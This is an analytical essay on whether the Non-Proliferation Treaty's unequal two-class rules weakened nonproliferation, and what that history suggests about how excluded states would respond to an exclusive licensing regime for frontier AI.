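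No known published experiment has varied whether nuclear rules treat states equally and then asked people whether their country should build a bomb. Such an experiment would not be hard to run in South Korea, for example. All respondents would read the same account of the threats their country faces. One group would then read that the treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons indefinitely, and another that every state, including those five, must give them up by a fixed date under the same inspections. If about 70 percent of one group supported building a bomb, a researcher would need roughly 1,250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference.

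The main difficulty is that universal disarmament would also remove the Chinese and North Korean arsenals, so people in the second group might want a bomb less because they felt safer. A third group could read that China and North Korea will disarm while the United States, Russia, Britain and France keep their weapons. If support for a bomb in that group were no higher than in the second, safety from nuclear-armed neighbours rather than fairness would explain the drop. The questionnaire would also have to ask separately about leaving the treaty and building a weapon, because people who feel insulted by the rules may want to leave without wanting a bomb.

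## Has the inequality weakened the treaty in other ways?

A government that resents the treaty can weaken it without building a bomb. It can refuse inspectors wider access, insist on enriching its own uranium, or abstain when others vote to punish a violator. If enough governments did this because of the two classes, the inequality would make proliferation easier even if it had led no state to want the bomb.

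### An inequality with no end date

Tannenwald argues in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that non-nuclear states could tolerate unequal rules while they got something in return and expected the inequality to end. Many of them now think the treaty just preserves the existing division for the benefit of the five recognized nuclear states. She points out that governments with no interest in a bomb make the same complaint. They could still use it as an excuse, for example to avoid the cost and intrusion of inspections.

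She lists other grievances besides the arsenals, the one-sided inspections and the lack of any check on disarmament. Only some states have nuclear protection, either their own or an ally's. Suppliers have also begun asking states that gave up the bomb to give up enrichment.

Tannenwald takes some of her evidence that such grievances affect outcomes from Cecilia Albin's study of the 1995 extension conference. In her summary, Arab consent to an extension without a vote depended on the resolution on the Middle East. Albin also called disputes over the disarmament promise "the single most important explanation" for the conference's failure to agree on a final declaration about the treaty's record. The grievances therefore led to a concession in exchange for the extension and helped prevent a final declaration, but the five nuclear-weapon states still got a permanent treaty.

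### Knopf's five routes

Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, asked whether progress on disarmament by the five nuclear-weapon states makes other states more willing to support non-proliferation. This question concerns the five states' conduct rather than their legal privilege, although slow disarmament makes the privilege look permanent.

In a *direct link*, the conduct of the five nuclear-weapon states prompts another state to seek the bomb. In an *indirect link*, it makes other states less willing to enforce the rules, which lowers the barriers for any state that wants the bomb. Most sceptics think there is no link. A few expect a *reverse link*, in which American cuts frighten allies into building their own weapons. Knopf groups the arguments under security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. He summarised his conclusions in the Belfer Center's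 *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*.

Sceptics say that governments worry about their neighbours, so disarmament by the five is irrelevant to them. That fits Pakistan, but India's rival China is one of the five. Security is also the basis for the opposite argument, that disarmament could lead American allies to doubt their protection and build their own bombs. Knopf's earlier research on security guarantees gives some reason to doubt this. He found that allies judge American promises by the quality of the relationship, defence cooperation and regular consultation, and pay little attention to the number of warheads.

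The institutional route is bargaining. Members can refuse new duties until the five nuclear-weapon states carry out their existing duty to pursue disarmament. This route is the easiest to document because diplomats bargain openly, but a government that bargains this way doesn't necessarily feel wronged.

The inequality could also weaken the treaty if its opponents use the grievance in domestic politics. In October 2026, for example, Iran's hardline Paydari Front called for withdrawal. According to Khatiri (2026), in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, the Front's statement included an objection to the division into haves and have-nots. But the Front also argued that recent wars had shown that Iran needed a deterrent, which would be a reason to want the bomb under any rules.

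Knopf thinks the strongest argument combines norms with psychology. People who believe someone has broken a bargain with them often react angrily, and an angry government might refuse to help enforce the treaty even though it would be worse off if another state got the bomb. In the ultimatum game, individuals similarly give up small sums of money to reject offers they consider unfair. This makes such a reaction by governments plausible, but it doesn't show that anger explains any particular vote or refusal.

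Knopf concludes that a direct or indirect link will matter "in some, but not all, cases" (quoted in Reif 2013), and he expects renewed disarmament to have a modest benefit. He reasons that some degree of link probably exists because neither side's arguments apply everywhere. This inference is a little hasty, because it shows only that a link could exist in some countries, and finding one takes evidence from those countries.

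### Smaller arsenals and support for the treaty

In *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, Kroenig (2016) analysed data from 1945 to 2011. He found no relationship between the size of the American arsenal and whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether states gave others sensitive nuclear help, or how they voted on proliferation in the UN Security Council. He concludes that other security, economic and political factors drive these decisions.

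His results count against the direct and reverse links. They count less against the indirect link, because Knopf says non-nuclear states care less about warhead numbers than about signs that the five nuclear-weapon states mean to keep their weapons indefinitely, such as a refusal to ratify the test ban. Security Council votes are also a narrow measure of cooperation, since the Council has only fifteen members at a time and five of them are the nuclear-weapon states.

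Other sceptics argue from recent history. New Paradigms Forum's *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?* observes that proliferation problems worsened over two decades in which the superpowers' arsenals shrank rapidly. Scheinman (2020), in *Making Sense of the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, makes a similar point about Iran and North Korea. But he also notes that states agreed on stronger inspections and tighter export controls in the 1990s, when the cuts were large. The end of the Cold War and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme could largely explain those agreements, so neither set of events proves much.

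President Obama's first years make a better test. In April 2009 he promised in Prague to seek a world without nuclear weapons, and a year later he signed New START, a treaty with Russia that limited both countries' long-range arsenals. The review conference of May 2010 then agreed on a final document, which the 2005 conference had failed to do after the United States refused to acknowledge disarmament steps it had accepted in 2000. The better atmosphere apparently helped to produce that agreement, but in 2010 the five nuclear powers still could not persuade the non-aligned states to accept stronger inspections, the cooperation they most wanted. Tannenwald could reply that the gesture was half-hearted, because Obama also promised a great deal of money to modernise the American arsenal.

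### Inspections, enrichment and enforcement

The clearest harm from resentment of the inequality is resistance to stronger inspections. After inspectors missed Iraq's programme, states negotiated the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more access. Well over a hundred states have accepted it, but efforts to make it the legal standard for all members have failed. Brazil's delegate told a preparatory meeting in 2013 that members should "shun attempts to further increase the imbalance" between the duties of the two classes. Scheinman, who doubts most claims about the benefits of disarmament, accepts that governments withhold support in this way. He adds that the same grievance has stalled proposals to discourage abuse of the withdrawal clause and to limit the spread of enrichment.

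Tannenwald says there is strong evidence that states refuse such measures because they seem unfair, not because they would not work. But a government could think a measure fair and effective and still refuse it for commercial or military reasons. Brazil, for example, enriches uranium, and inspections can reveal industrial secrets. Many states also accepted the protocol even though the five had not disarmed, which suggests that unfairness alone seldom decides whether a state accepts.

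Resistance to limits on enrichment often has more to do with comparisons among non-nuclear states. In 2013 South Korea and the United States postponed the deadline for a new nuclear cooperation agreement because Seoul wanted to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. South Korean leaders thought it unfair that Washington allowed Japan, another ally without nuclear weapons, to do both. Scheinman doubts that Arab states or Turkey would accept limits unless Iran did too. The United Arab Emirates did give up enrichment and reprocessing in its agreement with Washington, although it is also a non-nuclear state and lies across the Gulf from Iran.

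Votes on enforcement give the argument less support. Only three members of the IAEA's board voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, and two of them were Russia and China, which benefit from the inequality. Some of the abstentions may have come from governments that think the rules are unfair, but abstaining is also an easy way to avoid offending either side.

### A treaty with one class of members

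States that wanted equal rules eventually wrote the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a project of Mexico, Austria and a civil-society campaign. It dates from July 2017 and entered into force in January 2021. The treaty forbids every member to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Members must also help victims of nuclear explosions and clean up contaminated land, according to Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026).

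The prohibition treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). That is about two parties for every five non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scheinman found in 2020 that none of the signatories had nuclear weapons or an American nuclear guarantee. The prohibition treaty has therefore not removed any warheads, and it adds little to what most members had already promised. Its supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons disreputable, but it would take much longer than five years to judge whether it has.

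The prohibition treaty has not become a rival to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Delegates at its 2026 review conference affirmed that the two complement each other, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. No state has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty for it. Governments angry about the two classes of states used the prohibition treaty to press the five recognized nuclear powers, while remaining bound by their own commitments under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

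India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not joined the prohibition treaty, which sets the same rules for every member. If unequal rules were all that kept them from renouncing the bomb, at least one of them should have joined. India could fairly answer that equal rules are worth little to it while China remains outside the treaty.

### Three conferences without agreement

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty normally meet every five years to review it, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. They failed to adopt one in 2015, 2022 and 2026, the first time three conferences in a row had ended without one. The table uses the causes that Flatoff and Kimball give to separate what stopped agreement from the complaint about the two classes.

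| Conference | What prevented agreement | Connection with the two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The United States rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | Indirect: Arab states wanted Israel, a non-party, to disarm |
| 2022 | Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station | None |
| 2026 | The United States and Iran disagreed over a paragraph about Iran | Slight: Iran objected to criticism of itself and wanted a condemnation of the attacks |

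In 2026 the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, worked through several drafts in four weeks. The last one included the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping the language about Iran. Iran refused to accept it, and also objected that the president had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. On 22 May the president announced that there was no consensus and did not put the text to a decision. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls the Iran conflict the primary cause of the failure but says another dispute might have prevented agreement anyway.

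The disarmament complaint was that the five had already removed specific commitments from the draft, working together even while they accused one another over nuclear testing and new weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists the language that was dropped or weakened between the first draft and the last. That language included criticism of modernisation; mention of a successor to New START, which had expired in February; and the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession by the five, which was the draft's plainest denial that the two classes are permanent.

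Ireland, speaking afterwards for the New Agenda Coalition (which also includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa), complained that the group had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states. Iran accused the United States, Britain, France and the allies they protect of violating their disarmament duties, while defending itself against the charge of breaking the treaty. Japan, South Korea and some European governments were unhappy because the president had dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on the Ukrainian power station, apparently in response to Russian objections. These non-nuclear states wanted the text to be tougher on particular countries, so the conference did not split neatly into the two classes.

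The complaint about disarmament may still have made failure easier to accept. On the last day, Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, observed "widespread indifference" to the weakened draft among many of the treaty's traditional supporters. But non-nuclear states had not given up on the text altogether. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, credits the great majority of members with preserving the draft's support for the test ban despite strong American opposition.

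The size of the arsenals does not reliably predict whether these conferences succeed. The 1985 conference reached consensus although stockpiles were close to their Cold War peak and Israel had bombed an inspected reactor in Iraq four years earlier. The 2015 conference failed despite decades of cuts. Chatham House attributes the 1985 agreement to the superpowers deciding to set aside their quarrels, which they have not done recently.

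### Staying in while complaining

The best counterargument is that only North Korea has announced its withdrawal since the treaty took effect in 1970. After the 2026 conference Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to assume others would keep their promises if the five did not keep theirs. That assumption has mostly held so far. The number of nuclear-armed states is the same as it was about thirty years ago, and even Iran is still a member of the treaty.

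Membership is only a rough measure of support, however. A state might stay even if it thought the treaty deeply unjust, because leaving would alarm its neighbours, invite sanctions and release only itself from the rules. The long record of membership shows that resentment has been weaker than the reasons to stay, but it is little evidence of how much more the members might have agreed to if they had thought the rules fair.

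The inequality may be one reason the treaty still has no penalty for withdrawal. Resentment of the two classes of states has helped to block proposals to change the withdrawal clause, but a treaty with equal rules might well have no penalty either, because governments of every kind like to be able to leave.

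## Would exclusion push states harder towards frontier AI than towards the bomb?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lost some cooperation because its rules were unequal, but no government is known to have built a bomb for that reason. An exclusive licensing regime for frontier AI would also create two classes of states. The excluded states might complain but comply, as most non-nuclear states did under the treaty. Or they might resist much harder, because AI, unlike a bomb, is useful every day.

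### Objections to the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow kind of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the dangers, and the technology changes fast and unpredictably. Syed Akbaruddin, formerly India's ambassador to the United Nations, writes in the Hindustan Times that inspectors can count nuclear material and watch missile silos, but people can copy a model, hide it or use it over the internet.

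Hatz replies that most of these works do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Researchers can use nuclear history to find concepts for describing rivalry between states, learn from policies that failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Discovering that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful. This is a good defence of studying the history, but it does not justify concluding that few states would build frontier AI because few built the bomb.

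The nuclear record is mainly useful as evidence about governments, which presumably dislike being ranked low as much now as they did in 1968. Their response depends on what the technology is worth to them, what it costs and what they can get instead, and AI differs from the bomb in all three respects.

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from this that rivals will not find a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. They are probably right about why the Soviet Union refused, but the plan's unfairness cannot have started the Soviet bomb programme, because Soviet scientists had been working on a bomb since the war.

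### How the two technologies differ

| Factor | The bomb | Frontier AI | Push towards building, compared with the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Deterrence and prestige | Business, science, public services and defence | Stronger |
| Taboo on possession | Strong by the 1990s | None so far | Stronger |
| Evasion | A state must make or steal scarce material | Models can be copied, and some are free to download | Easier to get a good model, but not to build the best |
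| Capacity | Even poor states have managed it | Chips, power and talent are concentrated in two countries | Weaker |
| Substitute | An ally's security guarantee | Use of somebody else's model | Weaker while access lasts, stronger if it fails |

Governments have more reasons to want AI than they had to want the bomb. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) lists national security, economic growth and the wish for systems that work in a country's own languages and culture. Sovereign AI usually means a country's ability to develop and govern such systems itself. Prestige may add to the demand, since research on the Space Race suggests that it can drive competition over technology as well as weapons. But most of these are reasons to use advanced AI rather than to build it, since a hospital or a bank needs a good model and cares much less about who built it.

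Having AI also carries no stigma. India called its 1974 nuclear device peaceful and Israel still won't confirm that it has nuclear weapons, but governments announce new AI models publicly. A licensing regime would presumably try to create a taboo by making unlicensed development illegal. But the taboo against nuclear weapons took decades to form, even though they could destroy cities. It would be harder to persuade people that a neighbouring country is wrong to have a tool for translation and coding.

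Evasion is easier mainly because of *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights, the trained numbers that make the model work. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter these models without the developer's permission. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, gives the example of DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025 by a Chinese company working under severe American restrictions on chips. The company claimed the model rivalled the leading closed models at a fraction of the cost. A state can also *distil* a large model by training a smaller one on its answers. Chips can also be smuggled. American prosecutors broke up a network that had shipped at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025.

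Gomes argues that restricting access without offering an alternative moves activity to places where nobody can monitor it. He may be right about users, for whom a downloaded model is a good replacement. Copying is less useful to a government that wants to be at the frontier, because it yields only what somebody else has already made and depends on others continuing to publish. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned after the events of June 2026 that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

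The biggest difference between AI and the bomb in the other direction is capacity. Akbaruddin cites a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power of the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, China has 15 percent, and everyone else shares the remaining 10. Gomes gives nearly the same shares from 2025 data, so the two figures may not be independent. He also cites a 2024 count of the regions where the public can rent AI processors from cloud companies. The United States and China had 49, and the rest of the world had 52.

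Training costs are harder to estimate because developers rarely publish them. Sridhar Vembu, who founded the Indian software company Zoho, said in June 2026 that he would not want his government to spend "tens of billions of dollars" on catching up (The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026)). He is pursuing cheaper methods, which gives him a reason to make the usual ones sound expensive. States face other obstacles too. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen said that Europe lacks large data centres and enough electricity, and that its best-known developer, France's Mistral, had "fallen far behind" over two years.

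Pakistan and North Korea show that a poor country can build a bomb if its leaders want one badly enough. A 1945 design can still destroy a city, so a state that builds one forty years late has a deterrent. The AI frontier, by contrast, keeps moving, and a state that took three years to match today's best model would still be behind. It would have to keep spending indefinitely to stay in the top class.

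A second-rate model can still be useful. The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an early version of the model behind ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. As older abilities become cheaper, more governments will find that a model some way behind the best does most of what they need. Gomes points out that being able to use a model cheaply doesn't mean being able to train one, and a government that uses a foreign supplier's cheap service still depends on that supplier.

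The last difference is that an excluded state can buy access to frontier AI, whereas nobody rents out nuclear weapons. The closest nuclear equivalent is a security guarantee. Bought access and security guarantees both depend on another government keeping its word, but allies can believe in a guarantee for decades because only a crisis tests it, while every use of a model tests access and users notice immediately when it stops.

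Together, these differences suggest that exclusion would make more states want their own AI than ever wanted the bomb, but that fewer could reach the frontier. We would expect many national models of modest ability and heavy use of copied ones. The main exception would be a large state that feared a rival's AI as India feared China's bomb. If advanced AI turns out to decide wars, such a state may try to build it whatever it costs.

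### An invented choice between building and buying

Suppose a middle-sized country, Orvenia, can buy access to the best foreign model or build its own. Using invented figures, the foreign model is worth $10 billion a year to Orvenia's economy and costs $2 billion a year, for a net gain of $8 billion. A national model would cost $5 billion a year and, because it would be less capable, be worth only $6 billion, for a net gain of $1 billion.

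If access is reliable, Orvenia buys, and resentment alone doesn't easily change that. Even if its leaders would pay 2 a year to escape the humiliation of depending on foreigners, buying is still better, by 6 to 1.

Now suppose the supplier's government may cut off access. Let *q* be the chance of this in any year. In a year without access Orvenia pays nothing and gains nothing, but it loses 20 because its banks and hospitals have built their systems around the model. Its expected gain from buying is

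8(1 − *q*) − 20*q* = 8 − 28*q*.

Building is better when this falls below 1, which happens once *q* is more than one in four.

Orvenia can also buy access and keep an open-weight model ready as a spare, at a cost of 0.5 a year. In a year without access, the spare is worth 4 and reduces the disruption from 20 to 5, so Orvenia loses 1 before paying for the spare. The expected gain is 8(1 − *q*) − *q* − 0.5, or 7.5 − 9*q*.

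| Chance of a cut-off in a year | Buy access only | Buy access and keep a spare | Build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **8.0** | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 5.2 | **6.6** | 1.0 |
| 25% | 1.0 | **5.25** | 1.0 |
| 75% | −13.0 | 0.75 | **1.0** |

The spare is the best choice when the yearly risk is between about 3 and 72 percent. This resembles hedging in the nuclear cases, though it is cheaper and involves no secrecy. On these numbers, a sensible government would insure itself against unreliable access at a much lower risk than would justify building frontier AI itself.

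This result depends on Orvenia having an open-weight model as a spare. If a licensing regime also banned open-weight models, Orvenia would have to choose between the first and last columns, and a one-in-four risk would be enough to make it build its own model. The numbers also leave out war. If a hostile neighbour had advanced AI and Orvenia's army expected to lose access just when it needed it, a national model could be worth 20 instead of 6, and Orvenia would build one even if the supplier had always been reliable.

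### Ranked in 2025, cut off in 2026

The United States has recently both ranked other countries and cut some of them off from advanced AI chips. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none. Most of the rest, including India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, faced limits on how many they could import. The rule would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

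This was a more elaborate ranking than the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, and it put some American allies below others. The European Commission objected at once that it restricted some EU members and not others. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. It thought the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. It also thought the rule would burden American companies, which may have mattered more. Still, the administration wanted to keep America's lead in AI, and even so it decided that announcing a formal ranking of friendly countries was a mistake.

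The framework did not last long enough to show whether being ranked makes states build frontier AI, but it still comes up in the debate. An opinion article in The New Indian Express, published after the events of June 2026, describes India as still subject to the framework's quantity caps, although the rule had been withdrawn more than a year earlier.

The cut-off came on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. The government cited national security but gave no details in writing. Anthropic understood that officials had learned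 of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and it called the finding too narrow to justify withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Earlier American controls had concentrated on chips and tools, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes, so this was a new kind of restriction. It also treated all foreigners the same, whether British or Chinese. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

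A European Commission spokesman said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. European researchers agreed that it was a warning but disagreed about whether Europe should build such models or buy access to them, the same choice Orvenia faced. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted a joint European project like the aircraft maker Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with the United States in building the models. He suggested securing access through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by threats over trade.

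The loss was more practical in India. Das and Aryan (2026), in *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, report that security firms and other businesses had started building products around the two models. India had joined Anthropic's cyber-defence programme only weeks earlier. The head of one Indian security company said losing Fable 5 would hardly matter but losing Mythos 5 was a setback.

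The Indian government first asked for access back, and a senior official said that India would raise the matter through diplomatic channels. By 25 June S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, said that American officials had told his delegation that access "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*). He added, "I think that was an assurance." Only the Indian side has described the promise, and nothing suggests that it is binding. India had also asked a powerful state for a guarantee in 1967, but this time it obtained an assurance, at least for now.

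India had also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for building AI supply chains without China, in February 2026. As it had with the nuclear suppliers' waiver of 2008, India accepted better treatment for itself without any change in who controls the technology.

### What governments have spent

The June order prompted much talk of independence. Budgets are better evidence than talk, but a government can call any industrial subsidy "sovereign AI", and most 2026 budgets were under discussion before the order.

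India's main programme, the IndiaAI Mission, dates from March 2024, so neither the Diffusion Framework nor the June order can have caused it. Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) puts its budget at ₹103.7 billion, a little over $1 billion. About 44 percent is for computing power and 19 percent, roughly $200 million, is for developing general-purpose models. That $200 million is around a hundredth of even the low end of Vembu's "tens of billions". Das and Aryan report that the government was looking to increase the budget substantially in the programme's second phase. It was doing so before the cut-off, though the order may have strengthened the case for an increase.

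The models are useful but do not look like an attempt at the frontier. Asianet Newsable's *IndiaAI Mission* lists none larger than one from the Indian company Sarvam AI, which has 105 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Three more models appeared later in 2026, and officials stressed that government offices and companies could run them on computers with no internet connection. Nobody abroad can switch off a model like that, so it would work well as a backup to foreign models. But two of the three were trained on Google's cloud computers, and India still imports its best chips.

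On 15 July 2026, a month after the order, India's cabinet approved a second semiconductor programme worth ₹1.27 trillion, about twelve times the IndiaAI Mission (Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026)). The programme was probably not a reaction to the order, because officials could hardly have designed so large a programme in a month. The government justified it by economic growth, secure supply chains and technological leadership. Those are worries about dependence, and a treaty that treated every state equally would not remove them if the factories stayed where they are.

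Britain has budgeted far less for sovereign AI than its technology executives wanted. At the end of September they asked the government to invest £20 billion, warning that the country risked losing resilience and influence (Woollacott (2026), *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). The autumn budget provided £140 million, which the industry body techUK calls "modest by global AI investment standards" in *Budget Bytes* (2026). The comparison is slightly unfair, because the government also has a wider £1.1 billion sovereignty plan, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*, and the executives might have received some of that money.

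The same British budget gave more than £415 million to AI security, about three times as much as to sovereign AI. The package included a biosecurity programme that comes with up to £200 million in credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. Five months after Washington cut off British users along with everyone else, Britain still planned to rely on American models for sensitive work.

Even the AI projects that governments call sovereign often depend on foreigners. In February 2026 the United Arab Emirates agreed to set up a large AI supercomputer in India. According to Joshi, Emirati money will pay for American chips that operate under Indian law. She also cites a finding that Nvidia, an American company, supplied the processors for 52 percent of the AI infrastructure projects that one think tank tracked worldwide. She concludes that most countries cannot realistically become fully independent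 and should aim to manage their dependence.

No government is known to have started a frontier AI programme because of the June order. This is limited evidence of how states would respond to permanent exclusion, since the cut-off lasted nineteen days and ended with a promise to at least one affected country. A government that expected to be shut out for good would have more reason to spend, and some spending prompted by the order may not appear until the 2027 budgets.

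### Speeches at the United Nations

Governments complained more freely in New York that September. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from eleven of them, and a common theme was that most countries are excluded from control of AI.

Pakistan came closest to the old argument about the nuclear treaty. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that he took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" by a few countries or companies. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that every country has a right to develop its own models in line with its priorities. His position resembles Iran's claim to a right to enrich uranium more than India's old attack on the nuclear powers, because he defended India's freedom to develop the technology and did not demand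 that anyone else give it up.

Most of the others wanted a say in the rules or help in using the technology. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa asked for an African role and tied it to the continent's minerals. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which supplies much of the world's cobalt, did the same and supported a fund to help poorer countries build their capacity. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access. Nigeria's vice-president objected to caution itself, refusing to surrender his country's future "to paranoia". President Javier Milei of Argentina went further and opposed any regulation of AI in advance, so equal rules would not have satisfied him either.

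China, which has far more AI capacity than any of these countries, also makes the fairness argument. In July Xi Jinping warned that unequal access could create a "new historical injustice" and promised training for developing countries. Akbaruddin notes that Chinese officials have reportedly discussed restricting foreign access to China's best models. If they do, countries that turned to China after June 2026 would still depend on a supplier that can cut them off.

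These speeches are as weak a guide to motives as those about the nuclear treaty, but they are easier to check. A government with a secret bomb programme had reason to lie about its aims, whereas no government yet has to hide an AI programme, so anyone can compare its speeches with its budget. Barbados complained even though it has no prospect of building a frontier model, much as Mexico did in 1968. India's national programme was already more than two years old when India made its claim, and it still spends far too little on models to reach the frontier.

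## What would an exclusive AI licensing regime have to offer those it excludes?

A regime that licensed only a few developers could still give other governments much of what they asked for at the United Nations in September 2026. The concessions it would need to offer depend partly on how it decides who may build frontier AI, and current proposals differ widely on this.

### Who would get a licence

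Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, borrows openly from the nuclear rules. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and eventually inspect large data centres. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, member states would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant, though they could reconsider once that state complied. The refusal would hurt because a state could not rely on a stockpile of chips that go out of date within months or years.

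The agreement would apply one standard to every importer. But Belfield also suggests that the United States, its democratic allies and leading Western companies pool their frontier training in a joint project, and he thinks the agency would probably not include China. A state could then qualify for chips but have no part in building the most capable models. Of current proposals, this joint project comes closest to an exclusive licence, because membership would depend on whether a state is an ally rather than on whether it is safe.

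In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed certifying whole jurisdictions. An international organisation would check how well a country regulates AI, and the country would supervise its own developers. Belfield compares their plan with the international bodies for aviation and shipping. The plan does not limit how many countries can qualify.

Other drafts would stop frontier training for everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would cap the computing power used in a training run, track chips to verify the cap and ban some research. People could keep the AI applications they already have. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the agreement would start between those two countries, with others joining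 later, and the members of an Executive Council could amend it.

Such a cap binds all states equally but preserves the lead of whoever is ahead when it starts. India objected to the test ban on the same grounds in 1996. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has another draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with a preamble about preventing superintelligence "under present conditions". If conditions changed, somebody would have to decide who could resume first, which would raise the question of licences again.

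The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, proposes constraints on development and deployment that outsiders can verify and audit. Governments could apply such constraints to a closed list of developers or to anyone willing to accept them.

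The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has the broadest political support so far. Finland and Norway launched it on 21 September with the backing of 22 leaders. The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the call is not binding and specifies no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch.

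| Proposal | Who could build frontier AI | Classes of state |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Any state that the agency finds compliant | None fixed, though chip exporters control entry |
| Allied joint project | The United States, its democratic allies and their companies | Fixed by alliance |
| Certified jurisdictions | Developers in any certified country | None, one standard |
| Halt or cap | Nobody above the cap | None, but the existing lead remains |
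| Martin and Kelly | Developers under audited constraints | Depends on who may apply |
| Finland–Norway call | Companies that accept testing | None, one standard |

### A closed list or a test

The nuclear record gives less support to an open standard than its advocates might hope. No government is known to have built a bomb because the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested one before 1967. A closed list of AI developers might also lead to many complaints but few unlicensed programmes.

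The better argument for licensing any state that meets a test of safety standards is that it rewards compliance. Without a test, the regime may end up rewarding states that develop the technology despite being excluded, as the 2008 waiver rewarded India, which had built its weapons outside the NPT.

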